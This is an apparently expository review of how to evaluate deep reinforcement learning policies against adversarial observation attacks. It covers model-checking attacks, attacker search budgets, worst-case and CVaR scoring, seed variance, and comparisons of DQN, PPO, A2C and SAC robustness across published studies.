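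The evaluator also has to measure the property at the right time. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) notes that an intruder can take over a computer and lose it within one simulator step. Neither the reward nor the observation at the end of the step records this. The paper instead uses the maximum number of computers the intruder controls at any point, which is three in its example, although only two are still compromised when the step ends.

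### Attacks on a formally stated property

A single numerical penalty often cannot express the failure an operator cares about. A taxi company may want to distinguish a taxi that never collects its passenger from one that collects the passenger and then drives around forever. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (Gross, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes such failures in a formal language for the probabilities of events over time. For example, P(F≤100 collision) is the probability of a collision within 100 steps. Formulas in this language can also require one event to come before another.

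*Model checking* computes these probabilities exactly instead of estimating them from sample episodes. It needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every transition. With the policy fixed, the probability of moving from each state to each next state is known. A model checker builds all the states the policy can reach and calculates the probability of the failure. It then repeats the calculation with FGSM attacking one chosen reading in every state. The *property impact* of that reading is the absolute difference between the two probabilities. This doesn't show whether the attack made the failure more or less likely, so an evaluator should also check the direction of the change, as the early attacks in CyberStrike show.

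A second method finds the worst attack on the chosen reading. For every state, the program tries all the permitted false values and lists the actions they produce. It then calculates the highest probability of failure an attacker could cause by choosing from these lists. The attacker can always leave the reading unchanged, so this covers every choice of when to attack.

| Failure | Reading attacked | Impact of FGSM on that reading | Impact of the worst attack on it | Impact of FGSM on all readings |
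|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives forever with a passenger | Job-finished flag | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger | Fuel gauge | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Collision | One position reading | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Power blackout | Non-renewable supply | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trader goes bankrupt | Selling price | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0 |

Attacking every reading had no effect in the two taxi cases. Gross and colleagues explain that some failures require the policy to keep making some correct decisions. For example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can run out of fuel with one on board.

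The bankruptcy result gives reason to doubt rankings that rely on FGSM, including the one for CyberStrike. Attacking the selling price with FGSM seemed almost harmless, but a better attack on the same reading would usually bankrupt the trader. When a component has only a few possible values, the evaluator should try them all.

On a laptop, the property impact calculations took 2 to 213 seconds and the worst-case ones 2 to 65, but these were small problems with whole-number readings. Both methods run out of memory on larger problems, and the worst-case method does so sooner because it has to track more actions. The approach would not work for a policy that takes camera images as input. An evaluator could use it on a simplified model of the task, but the result would apply to that model.

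Gross and colleagues also tried to repair the taxi policy by training it for another 5,000 episodes against attacks on the job-finished flag. The impact of attacking that flag fell to 0, but for every other reading it was now 1. The evaluator therefore has to rank every reading again after a repair, including those that previously looked safe.

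## How many attackers to run and how to score the results

After choosing a threat, an attack and an outcome to measure, an evaluator must decide how many versions of the attack to run. Learned attacks such as SA-RL and PA-AD have *hyperparameters*, settings like the learning rate that the evaluator fixes before training, and a badly tuned attacker does little damage. The *worst-case return* is the lowest return across all the attackers tried, so it is only an upper limit on the true worst case and can fall as the evaluator tries more.

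If 5 out of 2,328 possible attackers would break a policy, an evaluator who runs 30 at random has a 94% chance of missing all five. With 200 attackers, the chance is still 64%. Andam and colleagues cite earlier work that used 30, 50 and 216 attackers, and complain that researchers often don't report which settings they tried.

### Strong settings differ between policies

Andam and colleagues provide the evidence that attacks need retuning for each victim. They tested policies for simulated robots, each trained with one of six defences. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA train the policy against a learned attacker. SA-Reg, Radial, WocaR-RL and the team's own method, Advis, add a robustness term to the training objective. Against each defence, the team trained 432 PA-AD attackers, one for every combination of the learning rates and other settings they tried.

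For each defence they picked out the 5% of configurations that produced the lowest returns, about 22 of them, and compared these sets using *Jaccard similarity*:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score for two sets of configurations is the number in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets. Two sets of 22 drawn at random from 432 would share about one configuration and score about 0.03, while two sets that shared half their members would score 0.33. The team found low overlap across the six defences.

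Retuning is therefore sensible, but the overlap does not measure how much a badly chosen setting would weaken an attack. On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack reduced the Radial policy's return only from 4,054 to 4,028. Most attackers must have had nearly the same small effect on it, so its "strongest 22" were probably close to arbitrary and would overlap little with any other set even if strong settings transferred perfectly. A more informative test would attack each policy with the settings that worked best on another, and report how much less damage they did than the policy's own best settings.

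### Choosing a search budget

The full suite has three kinds of learned attack. The numbers below come from a companion paper by the same team, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), and cover one training method on one task.

| Attack | Configurations | Attackers (three seeds each) | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
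| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 |
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 432 | 172 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 |

Testing six methods on one task took about 8,292 CPU-hours. Running the suite against a single policy would take about 22 hours on a 64-core machine, which is practical for anyone planning a high-stakes deployment. The companion paper describes all 2,328 attackers as different configurations, but the search lists in both papers contain only 776 configurations. The rest are repeats with new random seeds, which add less variety than new settings would.

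PA-AD used two-thirds of the computation but found the lowest return in only one of the 18 combinations of method and task. Robust SARSA, which needed the least computation, found it in ten, and SA-RL in seven. The most striking case was a PA-ATLA policy on Walker2d, whose return never fell below 3,737 against 1,896 SA-RL and PA-AD attackers but dropped to 1,624 against Robust SARSA. An evaluator with limited computation should probably add a second kind of attack before adding hundreds of settings for the first. PA-AD did much better in the 2021 tests, so the new defences, the new implementation or the settings tried may explain its weak results here.

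The team also asked whether a random search could replace the full grid. They attacked PA-ATLA policies with Robust SARSA, using 7, 14, 28 or 56 randomly chosen configurations. None of the random searches found a stronger attack than the grid did, though the larger ones came close. This is roughly what simple probability predicts. The chance that n random draws include at least one of the strongest 5% of settings is

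1 − 0.95ⁿ

which is 30% for 7 draws, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56. An evaluator needs 59 draws for a 95% chance, or 299 to find one of the strongest 1%. These are the strongest settings within the range searched, so if the best ones lie at the edge of that range, the evaluator should widen it.

Saved results can show whether enough attackers were run. The evaluator shuffles the attackers many times, averages the lowest return so far across the shuffles, and plots it against the number of attackers. If the curve is still falling at the end, more attackers would probably find a lower return. A flat curve is weaker evidence that enough were run, since all the attackers may miss the same weakness.

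When testing a single policy, the evaluator can stop early if an attack pushes the return below the failure threshold and does so again on new episodes. When comparing policies, the evaluator has to run the same amount of search against each one. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes about seventy attacker training runs per agent. This is a small search compared with the larger suite's, but it is fair because the number is the same for every method.

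### Turning many returns into one score

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attackers against two policies. Policy A scores 3,000 against 19 of them and 0 against the other. Policy B scores 2,500 against all 20.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,850 | 2,500 |
| Median | 3,000 | 2,500 |
| CVaR at 5% | 0 | 2,500 |
| Worst-case return | 0 | 2,500 |

The *mean* is the sum of the returns divided by the number of attackers. The *median* is the middle return when they are sorted. Both rank A first, although anyone who finds the one effective attack can make A fail completely. Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they tested five agents against 432 PA-AD attackers. One agent had no catastrophic failures, but both the mean and the median ranked it below an agent with several near-zero returns.

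The mean and median scores across attackers are useful if the attackers represent conditions the policy will meet at random, such as different kinds of sensor fault, but they are misleading for a deliberate attacker, who will use whichever attack works.

*CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is the average over the worst stated fraction of attackers. With n returns sorted from lowest to highest,

CVaR_α = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k, where k = αn

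At α = 5% and n = 20, k is 1, so CVaR is the lowest return. At α = 100%, it is the mean return. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α when rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one when ordinary attacks also matter. The choice of α can change the ranking. On Walker2d, Advis had the higher CVaR for α up to 2%, and SA-Reg did for larger values.

A weakness of CVaR is that the evaluator chooses the attackers and can raise a policy's score by adding weak ones. Suppose the evaluator adds 180 badly tuned attackers to the original 20, and A scores 3,000 against each of the new ones. The worst 5% is now ten attackers, and A's CVaR rises from 0 to 2,700, which is better than B's 2,500. A has not changed, and the attack that reduces its score to 0 still works.

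Adding weak attackers does not change the worst-case return, so this should be the main score for a policy that may face a deliberate attacker. However, it depends on a single attacker, which makes it sensitive to noise and to how many attackers the evaluator ran. It also doesn't show how hard the attack was to find, so the evaluator can also report the share of attackers that caused a failure. If one in 20 succeeds, a real attacker with a similar list of settings should expect to need about 20 attempts.

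All of these scores apply to one attack budget. To cover a range, the evaluator can plot the lowest return found, R(ε), against the budget ε and take the average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by its width:

(1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max R(ε) dε

Andam and colleagues ran Robust SARSA at three budgets on Walker2d. The area column below is calculated from their figures by joining the measured points with straight lines.

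| Method | Clean | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 | Area ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 410 | 107 | 1,949 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 542 | 476 | 1,177 |
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 1,936 | 910 | 2,950 |

SA-Reg has a much larger area than Radial but does worse at the two larger budgets. Nearly 90% of its area lies between no attack and ε = 0.05, with no measurements in between. If its return collapses at ε = 0.01, the true area is far smaller. The area is a reasonable summary when the attacker's budget is unknown and the evaluator has measured many points. When the threat statement fixes a budget, the return at that budget matters more.

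The full curve is still worth reporting, because Schott and colleagues found that a policy can overfit to the attack sizes used in its training.

Each attacker's return is itself an average over episodes, so it can also hide failures before any of these scores are calculated. Andam and colleagues use the *interquartile mean*, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of episodes and averages the rest. If an attack causes a return of 0 in 20% of episodes and leaves it at 3,000 in the others, the ordinary mean is 2,400 but the interquartile mean is 3,000. The measure is good for comparing algorithms because outlier episodes do not affect it. In a safety evaluation, those episodes may be the crashes, so the report should also give the failure rate under the strongest attacker.

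### Checking the study's own results

The main results are below, with the clean return first and the worst-case return second.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
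| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

WocaR-RL on HalfCheetah is the most dramatic entry. It had the best clean return on that task, but an attacker reduced its return to below zero. The original paper on the method, *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022), reported a clean return of 6,032 and a return of 4,269 under its strongest attack, with the same budget. Liang, Sun and colleagues had trained 100 attackers of each reinforcement learning type and 30 for Robust SARSA. The difference in results doesn't necessarily mean that they searched too little.

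The companion paper suggests a different explanation. Liang and colleagues designed WocaR-RL with a penalty for changing the action when the input changes slightly, much like the one in SA-Reg. The new study tested each method on its own, apparently without that penalty. When Andam and colleagues added the SA-Reg penalty, the worst-case return on HalfCheetah against the same suite of attackers rose from −89 to 4,397, slightly better than the original claim. The 2022 policy also had a memory, which the new one lacked. The collapse to −89 is therefore good evidence that the penalty matters, but it is little help in deciding how many attackers to run.

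The companion paper also weakens the case for Advis, which had the best worst-case return on all three tasks in the main study. Four of the companion paper's methods beat Advis on HalfCheetah and four on Walker2d, though none did on Hopper. On both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the methods that beat it included WocaR-RL and Radial with only the SA-Reg penalty added. Advis might improve with the penalty too, so these results don't settle which method is best, but they do show how much a ranking depends on which version of each competing method the evaluator tests.

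The team had good reason to rewrite the rivals' code, because they found a bug in the original SA-Reg program that had spread to most later ones. Early in training, the program added far too little of the random noise that its search for false observations needs. But rewriting creates other differences. The original Radial code used a different formula from the Radial paper, and the team implemented the paper's version, so their result does not test the program that produced Radial's own scores. They also left out one competing method, ACoE, because it had not converged after 2 million training steps.

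They also used the same test to choose the final policies and to score them, which inflates the scores. They trained each method with many settings, removed the policies with poor clean returns, tested the rest against 20 attackers, and ran the full attack suite on those that remained. They then reported the policy that did best under the full suite. Suppose ten policies all have a true worst-case return of 2,000, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 300. The best of the ten will score about 2,460 on average, just by luck.

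This affects every method, but not necessarily equally. Advis had at least 135 candidate settings, compared with at most 72 for SA-Reg and Radial, although WocaR-RL may have had as many as 324. The companion paper used a similar selection procedure, so it is not an independent check. Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing settings using one set of attackers and scoring the chosen policy against newly trained ones. The same problem arises when a vendor tunes a policy against the evaluator's published attack suite, so evaluators have good reason to keep some attackers private.

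### Seeds, episodes and intervals

An evaluation's results vary randomly with the seed used to train the policy, the seed used to train the attacker, and the starting state of each test episode. Confidence intervals computed without distinguishing these three sources of randomness mean very little.

Variation between training seeds matters for a claim about a training method but not for a claim about one finished policy, because the operator will deploy one particular set of weights. Andam and colleagues trained with three seeds per method, so a 95% confidence interval for the average extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of it. With eight seeds, it would extend about 0.8.

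Some teams report results only for a typical policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* uses the median of eight training seeds, and Liang and colleagues chose policies with medium performance from a set of 30. This keeps a lucky run from inflating the results, but it also leaves out the runs that turned out badly. An operator who retrains the policy every month may eventually deploy one from a bad run, so each new version needs its own test.

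Running more episodes against an attacker gives a more precise estimate of the policy's average return. If the standard deviation of returns across episodes is 500, 20 episodes give a 95% interval of about ±230, and 1,000 episodes give about ±31. Estimating failure rates takes more episodes. If no crash occurs in 20 episodes, a true crash rate of up to 14% is still consistent with the result. After 1,000 episodes without a crash, that upper limit is 0.3%.

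Small samples also distort the worst-case return, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low. If 2,328 attackers were all equally strong and the evaluator ran 20 episodes with each, the lowest average would be about 390 points below the true value. With 1,000 episodes each, as in the new study, it would be about 55 points below. Running the strongest few attackers again on new episodes removes most of this bias and takes very little extra computation once the attackers exist.

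The ± figures in the study are standard deviations between episodes, not confidence intervals. On Walker2d, SA-Reg's worst-case return is 401 ± 2,097. This wide spread suggests that the robot usually fell but walked normally in a minority of episodes, most of which the interquartile mean left out. Showing the distribution of returns would make this obvious. The team's software library, advrl, saves the return of every episode, so its users can publish the raw results and let readers calculate the score they prefer.

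A return reported with an interval, such as 1,569 ± 17, describes only the strongest attacker found. Running more episodes would not make the interval cover attackers that the evaluator did not try.

### The clean return given up for robustness

Robust training often makes a policy perform worse when nobody is attacking it. Liang and colleagues include a weight in their training objective that sets the balance between performance with and without attacks. Compared with ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah, their method raised the worst-case return from −660 to 4,269 and lowered the return without attacks from 7,117 to 6,032, a trade most operators worried about attacks would accept.

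Other cases are closer. If attackers target a share q of episodes, with clean return C and return under attack W, the expected return is

(1 − q)C + qW

The table compares Advis with SA-Reg, treating the reported figures as averages and assuming that every attacked episode faces the strongest attacker found.

| Task | Clean return lost by choosing Advis | Worst-case return gained | Attacked share at which they break even |
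|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 122 | 316 | 28% |
| Hopper | 955 | 441 | 68% |
| Walker2d | 1,502 | 1,754 | 46% |

On Hopper, the more robust policy has the higher expected return only if attackers target more than two-thirds of episodes. If only expected return mattered, this would rule the policy out for most uses. For a safety decision, the operator should instead set one minimum return for normal service and another for service under attack, and reject any policy that misses either.

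The percentage of clean return that a policy keeps under attack is a poor substitute for reporting its returns with and without the attack, because a policy that does nothing useful would keep 100%. On HalfCheetah, Radial keeps 99% of its clean return and Advis keeps 86%, yet Advis scores higher both with and without an attack.

The trade-off also depends on the training method. In the companion paper, Andam and colleagues automatically adjust the weight on robustness during training to keep the estimated loss under attack within a chosen tolerance. On HalfCheetah, adding this method to SA-Reg raised the worst-case return from 3,796 to 4,802 and slightly raised the clean return.

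A strict tolerance did not reliably produce a robust policy. On HalfCheetah, the version built on Radial scored 888 under the Robust SARSA attack with a tolerance of 10%, and 4,680 with a tolerance of 20%. The trained policies also did not always stay within the tolerance. On Hopper, a policy trained to lose at most 20% of its return fell from 2,276 to 1,074 under the strongest attack, a loss of 53%. The training program enforces the limit using estimates and approximations, so the tolerance a vendor quotes is a training target rather than a measured result.

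## Comparing the vulnerability of different training algorithms

Whether an operator can get a policy that is harder to attack by choosing one training algorithm over another, such as PPO over DQN, depends on where vulnerability comes from. If it comes mainly from the algorithm, training runs that differ only in their random seed should produce about equally vulnerable policies, and the ranking of algorithms should stay the same from task to task. If it comes mainly from the task, every algorithm should do badly on the same tasks. If it varies from policy to policy, two runs of one algorithm on one task can produce policies that differ greatly in vulnerability, so an evaluator can infer little from knowing which algorithm was used.

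Several studies have ranked training algorithms by how robust their policies are to adversarial attacks, and DQN was the least robust in two early ones. Most of these studies tested too few policies to show that the algorithm caused the differences.

### Early results on Atari games

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) compared DQN with TRPO and A3C on four Atari games. Like its successor PPO, TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy. A3C, which is related to A2C, uses many copies of the agent to gather experience in parallel. All three algorithms used the same network design, so network design can't explain any difference in their vulnerability.

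The team trained five policies for each game and algorithm, kept those that scored within 80% of the maximum, and used at most three. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one qualifying policy.

FGSM lowered the scores of policies from all three algorithms. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the score by half or more, even though the usual 8-bit image format is too coarse to record a change that small. DQN policies were the most vulnerable, especially to L∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

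Part of that gap may come from how the policies pick actions. DQN always takes its top-scoring action, while TRPO and A3C train policies that sample actions from the probabilities they output. If an attack lowers the probability of the right action from 0.9 to 0.4 and makes a wrong one most likely, a policy that samples still acts correctly 40% of the time, but one that always takes its top action never does. Testing all the policies with their top action would have separated this effect from the effect of the training algorithm.

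Huang and colleagues also measured transfer, by computing an attack on one policy and using it on another. Attacks worked best on the policy they were computed on, less well on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least well on a policy trained with a different algorithm, though even these did significant damage in most games. When the attacker could change a few pixels by a large amount, attacks computed on a policy from a different algorithm were nearly as effective as those computed on the target itself, so keeping the training algorithm secret offers little protection.

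Some attacks even transfer between games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021) describes a perturbation computed on an ordinary CrazyClimber policy that cut the performance of a Pong policy by 65.9%, even though the Pong policy had been trained to resist attacks. Networks that take screen images as input apparently share some weaknesses regardless of the game or algorithm. These results may not apply to policies that take only a few dozen sensor values as input.

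### Resilience and robustness

An attack through the observations combines two questions: how easily the attacker can cause a mistake, and how much harm the mistake does. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, isolate the harm by assuming that every attempt to cause a mistake succeeds. They start from the *adversarial regret*, which is the return the attack destroys by time T:

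regret(T) = R_nominal(T) − R_perturbed(T)

*Resilience* is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the largest possible regret. *Robustness* is the largest regret an attacker can cause with at most δ_max perturbations. A good policy therefore has a high resilience value and a low robustness value.

Behzadan and Hsu estimate both by training an adversary against the fixed victim. At each step, the adversary either does nothing or forces the victim to take the action with the lowest value under the victim's own estimates. The adversary loses 1 point for each forced action and, at the end of the episode, receives the difference between the maximum score and the victim's score. For the robustness measure, it receives a much larger penalty if it forces more than δ_max actions.

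The study tested one policy from each of three algorithms on CartPole, a toy task in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy earns 1 point per step, up to 500. PPO2 is an implementation of PPO.

| Victim | Forced actions for near-total failure | Return lost | Return lost with at most 5 forced actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
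| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

Behzadan and Hsu conclude that A2C is the most resilient and robust of the three and DQN the least. The resilience figures only weakly support this. A loss of 491 points out of 500 means the pole fell after about 9 steps, and the adversary chose the action in about 7 of them. Against A2C, it chose the action in about 9 of 12 steps. Because the adversary controlled roughly three-quarters of the episode, the figure probably depends more on how fast a pole can fall than on the policy.

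The differences are also small compared with the noise. During training, the adversaries needed 7.13 forced actions against DQN, 7.49 against PPO2 and 7.69 against A2C. The A2C figure rose by about 1 in the final test, more than the final gap between DQN and PPO2.

The policies differ much more clearly under the limit of five forced actions, because each has a chance to recover. DQN lost about twice as much as A2C. But DQN was trained for only 100,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for A2C and a million for PPO2, so its poor recovery may be due to shorter training rather than the algorithm. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations because it includes only one policy per algorithm.

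### Rankings that change with the task

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, tested more algorithms on simulated robots. They changed the robot's true state instead of its observation, for example by slightly shifting a joint, and then let the policy carry on. An optimiser searched for shifts that would make the robot fall or break another safety rule. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded. DDPG is an older algorithm for continuous actions.

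| Task | A2C | PPO | TRPO | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.18 | 5.27 | 1.97 | not tested | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 9.43 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 5.88 | 11.84 |
| Ant | 1.26 | 11.78 | not tested | 14.83 | 4.43 |

The size of the permitted shift differs between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable. PPO was the most vulnerable algorithm on Hopper and the least vulnerable on HalfCheetah. A2C did far better than PPO on Ant and far worse on HalfCheetah. A ranking of the algorithms based on only one of these robots would therefore not hold for all of them.

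The ranking also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. On Hopper, the PPO policy had the lowest failure rate of the policies under random shifts, at 0.41%, but the highest under optimised ones.

Xiong and colleagues used one ready-made policy for each combination, so the reversals could be due to the task or to luck in training. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by training five policies per method. It mostly covers methods designed to produce robust policies. A version of SAC trained with randomly varied physics did best when the physics changed or commands arrived late. A version of PPO trained against a learned attacker did best when observations or actions changed. Methods did not reliably do best against the kind of disturbance they were designed for, and Chen and colleagues warn that the ranking also depends on the task and the exact disturbance.

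### MITRE's transfer test

Bissey and colleagues ran their transfer test in CyberStrike, the hacking game. They trained three A2C policies and two DQN policies, all with two hidden layers of 256 units. The policies differed in how often the blue side's actions failed at random during training.

| Policy | Randomness during training |
|---|---|
| A2C-A | Increased in stages for all four success probabilities together |
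| A2C-B | Full from the start |
| A2C-C | Added to one success probability at a time |
| DQN-A | Added to one success probability at a time |
| DQN-B | None |

Each policy trained until it won 90% of games at its final level of difficulty. The team then used FGSM to compute attacks on each policy and ran each attack on all five policies, including the one it came from. Each attack changed one input and aimed for one of two target actions. One target was *no-op*, in which all four hackers do nothing. The other was the action the source policy used most often in lost games relative to won ones.

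They recorded three measures for each pair of policies:

- *Transferability* is how often the attack changes the victim's action at all.
- *Target transferability* is how often the victim takes exactly the target action.
- *Sub-action target transferability* is the proportion of the four hackers' individual choices that match the target.

The three measures can differ greatly. An attack that makes one hacker switch nodes counts as a success on the first measure, even if the victim's new action is nothing like the target.

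How often an attack changed the action depended mainly on which policy was under attack. For each A2C policy, the rate of changed actions was roughly the same regardless of which policy the attack was computed on or which action it targeted. Attacks computed on the same DQN policy they were used against produced the target action 45.8% of the time for DQN-A and 2.3% for DQN-B, while attacks transferred to either one from another policy never produced it. Transferred attacks on the A2C policies occasionally produced the target action, at about the same rate as direct attacks.

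Bissey and colleagues suggest that A2C may be more vulnerable to transferred attacks than DQN in this setting, and conclude that evaluators must measure transferability "on a per-algorithm basis". Their data better support measuring it for each policy. The direct success rates of the two DQN policies differ by a factor of 20. With only two values that far apart, a 95% confidence interval for the average DQN policy's rate is wider than the whole range from 0% to 100%.

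The policies also did not all train under the same conditions. DQN-B trained without any randomness, so winning 90% of its games was easier for it than for the others. Only A2C-C and DQN-A trained under the same conditions, which leaves one policy per algorithm for a fair comparison. The difference between the two DQN policies might come from the training conditions, the random seed or both.

The second target action also makes a successful transfer unlikely. The source policy takes this action in its own games, but another policy may never take it, because it is one of 6,561 possible combinations of choices for four hackers with nine options each. The evaluator should therefore record how often each victim takes the target action with no attack, and subtract that rate from the result. The no-op target is fairer because it is the same for every source. Transferred attacks never produced it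 on DQN either.

DQN may be vulnerable to direct attacks even if it resists transferred ones. DQN-A took the target action in nearly half of the direct attacks and in none of the transferred ones. Resistance to transferred attacks helps only against an attacker who lacks the weights and has to train a similar policy.

The A2C results have the opposite weakness. A direct attack that does no better than a transferred one may not be working properly. The A2C policies' gradients may have been of little use to FGSM, perhaps because most inputs in CyberStrike have only a few permitted values. If so, a better direct attack might show that the A2C policies are much more vulnerable than they appear here.

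*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017) provides further evidence that DQN is vulnerable to transfer, describing FGSM and JSMA attacks that transferred from one DQN to another. The two networks had similar designs and learned from the same recorded experience, which probably made transfer easier. In a second test, an attacker trained a replica of the target DQN, computed attacks on the replica, and used them to steer the target while it was still learning.

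### The RoAd-RL benchmark

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) present a software library for testing attacks and defences together. They trained DQN, PPO and SAC policies on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently, and on a simple highway simulator. They tested the six policies under every combination of four attack settings (FGSM, PGD, JSMA and none) and eight defence settings (including none), for a total of 192 configurations and 115,200 episodes.

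The score is the area under the curve of return against attack budget, for budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by the corresponding area with no attack or defence. A score of 1 means no damage. The scores without a defence were as follows.

| Task | Policy | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
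| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

SAC had the lowest score, 0.590 under PGD on LunarLander. Mohan and colleagues suggest that continuous policies give an iterative attack smooth gradients to follow. The comparison with DQN is slightly biased in SAC's favour, because the library limits attacks on continuous policies by the L2 norm and attacks on discrete ones by L∞. With LunarLander's eight inputs, an L∞ budget allows an L2 change 2.8 times as large as an L2 budget of the same size, so SAC lost more than DQN even though its attacker had a tighter limit. On the highway, with 25 inputs, the ratio is 5, which may help explain why SAC seemed unaffected there.

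According to Mohan and colleagues, PPO's scores on LunarLander exceeded 1 because small disturbances sometimes helped a policy that was little better than random. Dividing by that policy's small return without an attack then exaggerates the change. For example, a policy that scores 10 points without an attack and 14 with one has a ratio of 1.4, although both scores are very poor compared with the DQN policy's 273. The ratio is meaningful only when the return without an attack is well above zero.

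The PPO policy on the highway scored 1.000 under every attack and every defence. Some of those defences alter the observations drastically, so a policy that used its observations would almost certainly have acted differently under at least one of them. The policy may have learned to take the same action regardless of its observations, or the altered observations may never have reached it. Feeding it blank observations would be a quick check. Until someone runs this check, the result is not evidence that PPO is robust.

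PGD was also weaker than FGSM against DQN on both tasks. Mohan and colleagues take this to mean that one gradient step is enough to change a DQN policy's decision, but the attack settings may explain the result instead. Their PGD starts from the true observation and takes ten steps, each one-tenth of the budget. It can use the full budget on an input only if all ten steps push that input in the same direction, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget. More steps, or larger ones, might have reversed the result.

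Several defences did more harm than the attacks. On LunarLander, FGSM alone left DQN with a score of 0.793. Rounding the inputs to 4 bits lowered it to 0.547, clipping unusual values lowered it to −0.453, and a detector that replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered it to −2.018. The detector may have raised so many false alarms that the policy often acted on old observations.

Averaging the last three observations worked better on LunarLander, where it raised SAC's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752. On the highway task, the same defence cut SAC's score under FGSM from 1.002 to 0.541, although the attack alone had not lowered it. Mohan and colleagues recommend checking how a defence affects normal performance, and these results strongly support that advice.

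Because the library computes each attack on the policy alone, none of these scores measures robustness to an adaptive attacker. A false reading held for three steps would get past the averaging, so 0.752 is probably too optimistic.

The benchmark trained one policy per algorithm for each task and used three random seeds only for the test episodes, so the results compare six policies rather than three algorithms. Members of the same research group had earlier found DQN far more vulnerable on the highway task. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) report that FGSM raised a DQN policy's collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50 and cut its average reward from 30.63 to 5.87, a loss of 81%, compared with about 3% in RoAd-RL. They do not state the size of the attack, and a difference in attack size may account for much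 of the gap. Reading only one of the two papers would give the wrong idea of how vulnerable DQN can be on this task.

### Designing a fair comparison

A comparison of algorithms needs several policies from each, trained with different seeds. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), three policies trained with the same robust version of PPO and different seeds had almost identical average success rates under attack, at 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%. In the worst condition tested, their success rates were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%, so a study with one seed could have reported any of these three figures.

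The policies should also perform about equally well when nobody is attacking. One way to ensure this is to train every policy until it reaches the same clean return on the same version of the task, and then freeze it. The report should state how many runs never reached that return, because leaving them out makes an unreliable algorithm look better.

Matching the amount of training instead is difficult. Chen and colleagues gave PPO 2 million steps and SAC 1 million, because PPO learns less from each step. On Walker2d, PPO still finished in half the time (0.8 hours against 1.6), so no single budget could have equalised both steps and computing time.

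Network design is easier to control. In the same benchmark, the standard PPO networks for simulated robots have two layers of 64 units and the SAC networks have two layers of 256, so a difference in vulnerability between PPO and SAC policies could come from network size. Every policy in a comparison should have the same hidden layers, input scaling and amount of memory. The policies should also all choose actions the same way, either by sampling or by taking the most likely action.

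DQN needs discrete actions and SAC needs continuous ones, so a direct comparison between them also compares two versions of the task. PPO can handle both, so an evaluator can compare it with DQN on the discrete version and with SAC on the continuous one.

Each policy needs its own tuned attacks, with the same norm, budget and amount of search for every policy. The attackers should also be trained with more than one algorithm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* reports results for a SAC policy on HalfCheetah with a clean return of 10,985. An SA-RL attacker trained with SAC reduced this to −51, while one trained with PPO reduced it only to 936. With PA-AD, the PPO-trained attacker was stronger, reducing the return to 1,171, compared with 1,757 for the SAC-trained one. Using only PPO-trained attackers would have overestimated this policy's robustness.

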